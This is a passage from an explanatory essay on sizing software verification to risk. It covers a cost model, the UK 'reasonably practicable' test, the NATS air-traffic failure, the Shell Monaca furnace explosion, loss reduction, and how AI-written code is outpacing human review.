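| $1 billion | $10 million | 1.4 | $430,000 |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | 3.4 | $430,000 |

For the $10 million loss, the formula gives a negative number, so no extra checking is worthwhile. A unit of checking would cost $1 million and save at most $100,000.

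The justified depth of checking rises with the logarithm of the risk. A loss 100 times larger justifies two more units of checking, so the developers of the $100 billion system should spend about two and a half times as much on extra checks as those of the $1 billion system. Both systems then have the same expected loss, so the acceptable probability of failure falls in proportion to the loss, from about 1 in 2,300 to about 1 in 230,000. The levels of IEC 61508 also rise in tenfold steps.

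Buying too little verification costs more than buying too much. Developers of the $100 billion system who buy one unit too many waste about $0.6 million. If they buy one too few, they save $1 million but add $3.9 million to the expected loss, so they are $2.9 million worse off. A team that is unsure how much to check should therefore lean towards more.

Three of the assumptions are doubtful. One is that each unit of verification cuts the probability of failure tenfold. Voting among three programs cut failures by a factor of about 17 in the 1986 experiment, while stricter test coverage has shown little benefit of its own. Weaker verification doesn't necessarily mean that less of it is justified. If each unit only halved the probability of failure, the $100 billion system would justify 9.4 units. But a method that finds nothing new isn't justified, however large the potential loss.

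Verification may cost more as the target failure rate falls. When testing is the only evidence, demonstrating a failure rate ten times lower takes a test ten times as long. If cost is proportional to the length of the test, spending should rise with the square root of the potential loss, so a loss 100 times as large justifies ten times the spending.

The calculation also assumes that verification can detect every cause of failure. Suppose a tenth of the original probability comes from a mistake in the specification. Verification against that specification will never find it, so $100 million of expected loss remains in the $100 billion system however many units the developers buy. After the first unit or so, their money would be better spent on validation.

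### The British test of what is "reasonably practicable"

The calculation treats a dollar of checking and a dollar of harm alike, but British safety law gives more weight to the harm. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case about whether a mine owner could reasonably have secured the roof and sides of an underground road, the Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a safety measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says in *ALARP "at a glance"* that it expects employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. To leave out a further measure, the employer has to show that it would be grossly disproportionate, so a measure can be required even if it costs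 somewhat more than the harm it would prevent.

HSE has no formula for "gross", but it mentions rules of thumb from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Costs may be up to three times the benefits when the risk is to workers. For members of the public, the factor is two for low risks and ten for high ones. In the illustration, multiplying the harm by ten adds exactly one unit of checking, and multiplying it by three adds about half a unit. Since an extra unit wastes little and a missing one loses a lot, these factors protect against a wrong estimate with fairly little extra checking.

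HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion could kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. At 2003 values, those casualties are worth about £37 million. Analysts put the chance of an explosion at 1 in 100,000 per year, so the expected harm over the plant's 25-year life is £9,283. Multiplying that by ten, the company might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000 to remove the risk.

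That sum is small for a disaster that could kill 20 people, almost entirely because the estimated chance of an explosion is only 1 in 100,000 per year. If the plant relied on a program to prevent the explosion, and the evidence supported a figure no better than 1 in 1,000 per year, the same calculation would justify spending £9.3 million.

HSE does not let a company use such a calculation to avoid established good practice or to justify an intolerable risk. Some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, so a company that hasn't used cautious figures does not have a compelling case if its costs exceed the limit by less than that factor. HSE also ignores whether a particular company can afford the measure.

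Some lawyers and nuclear companies think the gross disproportion test goes too far. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk* notes that a judge in *Quantum v Baker* called the test an "unjustified gloss" on the words of the statute. The article also reports that a government taskforce on nuclear regulation, in Fingleton's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, wants the law to require only what is proportionate to the risk. Many companies and other interested parties had told the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) that interpretations of "reasonably practicable" encourage excessive caution and add cost and delay. The government accepted the recommendations in principle and promised to carry them out within two years, according to Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the future*.

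Others see less wrong with the present system. The campaign group Stop Sizewell C argues in its *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) that nuclear regulation is already generally proportionate. In Adelard's *Nuclear regulations in transition*, a safety consultant acknowledges that proportionality is hard to judge but describes having seen regulation work well.

In the illustration, replacing a factor of ten with a factor of one removes one unit of checking and leaves ten times as much risk. That may be sensible for hazards with a long statistical record. HSE argues that the extra weight on safety helps make up for imprecise estimates, which are usually least certain for rare and severe events. Failures of top-rated software are rare and severe, so the case for keeping the extra weight is stronger for them than for most factory hazards.

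### When nobody knows the likelihood

The formula needs a value for p₀, and testing cannot establish one for the most dangerous software. A tenfold error in p₀ changes the answer by only one unit. But if the developers of the $100 billion system believed that p₀ was 1 in a million, which is 10,000 times too low, they would buy no extra checking, and the real expected loss would stay at $1 billion.

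When the likelihood of failure is uncertain, one option is to use the highest value that the evidence does not rule out. That value may be close to 1 for an untested program with no safeguards, so the depth of checking depends almost entirely on impact, as it does for airliner software. This approach puts too many programs in the top class, so another criterion is needed to separate them, such as the control categories of MIL-STD-882E.

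Ashmore warns that assuming an extremely high failure rate for software distorts decisions in much the same way as assuming an extremely low one. If analysts treat a program's failure as certain, they may keep working on its backup when another part of the system has become the bigger danger. He recommends measuring the failure rate where possible, because an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough for most design decisions. A team can still start by assuming a high failure rate, then justify a lower one if its software passes several thousand simulated emergencies.

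Even when the estimated likelihood of a failure is correct, its average cost can be a misleading measure of the risk. A 1 in 100 chance of losing $100 billion has the same average cost as a certain loss of $1 billion, but a company might recover from losing $1 billion and not from losing $100 billion. Averages are useful to someone who faces many similar risks and can offset bad years with good ones, but they are a poor guide when a single failure would destroy the company or poison a river for a century.

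Because depth rises so slowly, giving irreversible losses more weight usually adds little checking. Counting such a loss at ten times its money value adds one unit. If no multiplier seems large enough, a cap on the probability is clearer than a price. Aviation uses such a cap, with a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures. Testing cannot confirm such a low rate, so designers need to arrange the system so that the program cannot cause the catastrophe by itself.

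### Who pays for the checking and who pays for the failure

The people who rate a system's risk often pay for the checks the rating requires. In the illustration, a developer who rates a potential $100 billion loss as $1 billion saves $2 million on checking but raises the expected loss by $43 million. The developer benefits from this only if others would bear the loss.

A race condition in old software caused the British air traffic failure of September 2026, and almost all of the cost fell on airlines and others rather than on NATS, the air traffic operator. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the failure cost the British economy about £33 million, with an upper estimate of £42 million. Including foreign airlines could raise the total to £76 million. The failure affected 70 British organisations.

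Suppose such a failure happened every year, and NATS could make it ten times rarer by spending an extra £1 million a year on checking. The country would save about £30 million a year. If NATS bore 2% of the cost of the failures, it would save about £0.6 million a year, less than the checking costs, so the spending would not be worthwhile for NATS financially.

NATS cannot act on financial grounds alone, because it has a regulator and legal duties on security and resilience. Still, the people who lost money or time had little recourse. The day after the failure, the trade body Airlines UK complained in *UK airlines comment & letter to Transport Secretary* (2026) that airlines "pick up the bill for the mistakes of others". The regulator, the CAA (2026), reminded airlines to look after stranded passengers but thought the passengers were unlikely to be entitled to compensation.

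Parliament could make NATS pay, but NATS might recover the money through the fees it charges airlines. The British safety test avoids the question of who pays by making a company count harm to the public as well as to its own staff. Under the main workplace safety law, though, the test covers only risks to health, safety and welfare, so an airline's lost revenue would not count.

Someone other than the maker could also rate the risk. Outsiders would struggle to estimate how likely a failure is, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX, but users often know its impact better than the maker does. A regulator could collect users' figures, such as what a day without departures costs an airline, and leave the maker's engineers to explain how the software might fail.

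### Eleven procedures at a Shell plant

A correct rating can also lead to the wrong response. Shell's plant at Monaca, Pennsylvania, heats ethane in furnaces to make ethylene, a raw material for plastic. On 4 June 2025, flammable gas flowed backwards into a furnace's firebox, met the lit pilot flames and exploded. *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (2026), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), puts the damage at $95 million. Fifteen employees had to evacuate, but nobody died or was seriously injured.

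According to Chemical Processing's summary of the CSB's findings, someone opened two motor-operated valves by mistake at the same time, which gave the gas a path into the furnace. Shell had assigned the task to a process control engineer who had never done it before and knew little about the process. The control screen showed three nearly identical valves, with labels that differed mainly in the last digit.

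Shell's hazard analyses had already identified this backflow as potentially fatal. Available engineered controls could have prevented it, but Shell had not configured them for a furnace in that isolated state. The company relied instead on 11 administrative controls, which worked only if workers and managers followed procedures.

Eleven controls that each failed one time in ten would all fail together once in 100 billion attempts, but only if their failures were independent. An inexperienced person at a confusing screen can cause several procedures to fail at once, much as student programmers working separately made the same geometrical mistake.

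Chemical Processing reports no fault in the control software among the CSB's findings, so checking the code more deeply would probably not have prevented the explosion. The CSB recommended that Shell find every hazard it had addressed only with administrative controls and, wherever the result could be death, serious injury or substantial damage, install an engineered control or make the design inherently safer. It also told Shell to prevent backflow in every mode of operation, and pointed to the process industry's counterpart of IEC 61508.

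Any rule that requires more checks for higher risks can lead people to add procedures instead of changing the plant, because procedures are cheaper and look just as good in an audit. A useful test of a control is whether an inspection could show that it doesn't work. An engineer can command both valves to open on a cold, empty furnace and see whether an interlock prevents it. A signed procedure can't be tested this way, and one that worked with an experienced engineer may fail with a new one.

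### Making the failure smaller

Developers can also reduce the loss rather than the likelihood of failure. In the illustration, cutting L tenfold has the same effect as one unit of checking, so it is worth $1 million. This holds only if checking works as well as the formula assumes. If a tenth of the failures come from a wrong specification, $100 million of expected loss remains after any amount of verification, and cutting the loss tenfold saves $90 million. Reducing the loss is therefore worth more to a team that has less trust in its checks.

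Releasing an update in stages works well for a fault that shows up immediately, like CrowdStrike's, but helps much less with one that takes years to appear. By the time two waypoints with the same name cause a failure, as they did at NATS, every user already has the software.

An independent safeguard catches a failure before it does harm, as the Therac-20's circuits did when its software made the same mistake that killed patients on the Therac-25. Removing the hazard is better still, because nobody then has to estimate its likelihood. If the Ariane 5 engineers had switched off the alignment function at lift-off, the rocket's horizontal velocity would not have caused the failure.

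Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies this way of thinking to AI, starting from Leveson's statement that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". He argues that people should expect AI models to fail and should concentrate on what happens next. One of his examples is a 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB found that the car's system was not designed to identify a crossing lorry and could not do so. Tesla could have made the system able to detect such lorries or, as Dobbe suggests, restricted it to situations where its mistakes cannot create a hazard, presumably such as roads that other vehicles cannot cross. Checking such a restriction is much easier than checking a vision system.

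Restricting a system makes it less useful, and a safeguard can move the risk to somebody else. HSE gives the example of fans, the sloping platforms on scaffolding that protect pedestrians from falling objects. The scaffolders who put them up risk falling, and HSE says fans should not go up if that risk, even after proper precautions, is greater than the risk to pedestrians.

### The changing price of checking

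AI models have made code much cheaper to write but have not made human attention cheaper, and this changes c, the price of a unit of checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized business software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. The paper analyses 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting.

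By April 2026, AI contributed to about 90% of the company's changes. The volume of changes was 3.1 times as high as in early 2025, but the company had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the volume of changes grew so much, the number without human review rose far more than their share did. Of every 100 changes before, about 11 had no human review. Of the 310 that replaced them, about 99 had none, roughly nine times as many. The number with a written human comment also rose, from about 39 to 65, so reviewers did more work than before but covered a smaller share of the changes.

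The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which He and colleagues read as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they add that reversals miss many defects and incidents. The company sells customer-support software, where most faults show up as complaints. A race condition that needs a one-millisecond coincidence would not show up in ten months of reversals, so the result is little evidence about whether a maker of infusion pumps could review its code this way.

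It is also unclear whether AI review is a cheaper version of the same check, because an AI reviewer may well miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code. If the two checks were equivalent, the formula would justify one more unit of checking for each tenfold drop in the price of a unit. But a company has no basis for assuming that an AI review cuts the probability of failure tenfold, or even by half, until it has planted faults in its own changes and counted how many the reviewer finds.

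He et al. recommend that companies plan review capacity as carefully as they plan output, and decide in advance which changes may go through without a human reviewer. A risk rating is a natural basis for that decision. The company could let AI review changes to a help page and keep its most experienced people for the code that moves a motor or opens a valve. This works only if the dangerous code is separate from the rest, so the incentive in IEC 61508 to keep safety functions small is more valuable now than when people wrote all the code.

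Of all kinds of checking, formal proof could gain the most from cheap AI labour. A computer checks the finished proof, so it doesn't matter if an unreliable model wrote it. Only a few projects, such as the CompCert compiler, have managed formal proof so far, but if models can write proofs cheaply, a company could afford one for a braking system. Deciding what to prove would still cost about as much as it does now, because someone would have to measure, for example, how long people take to cross the road.
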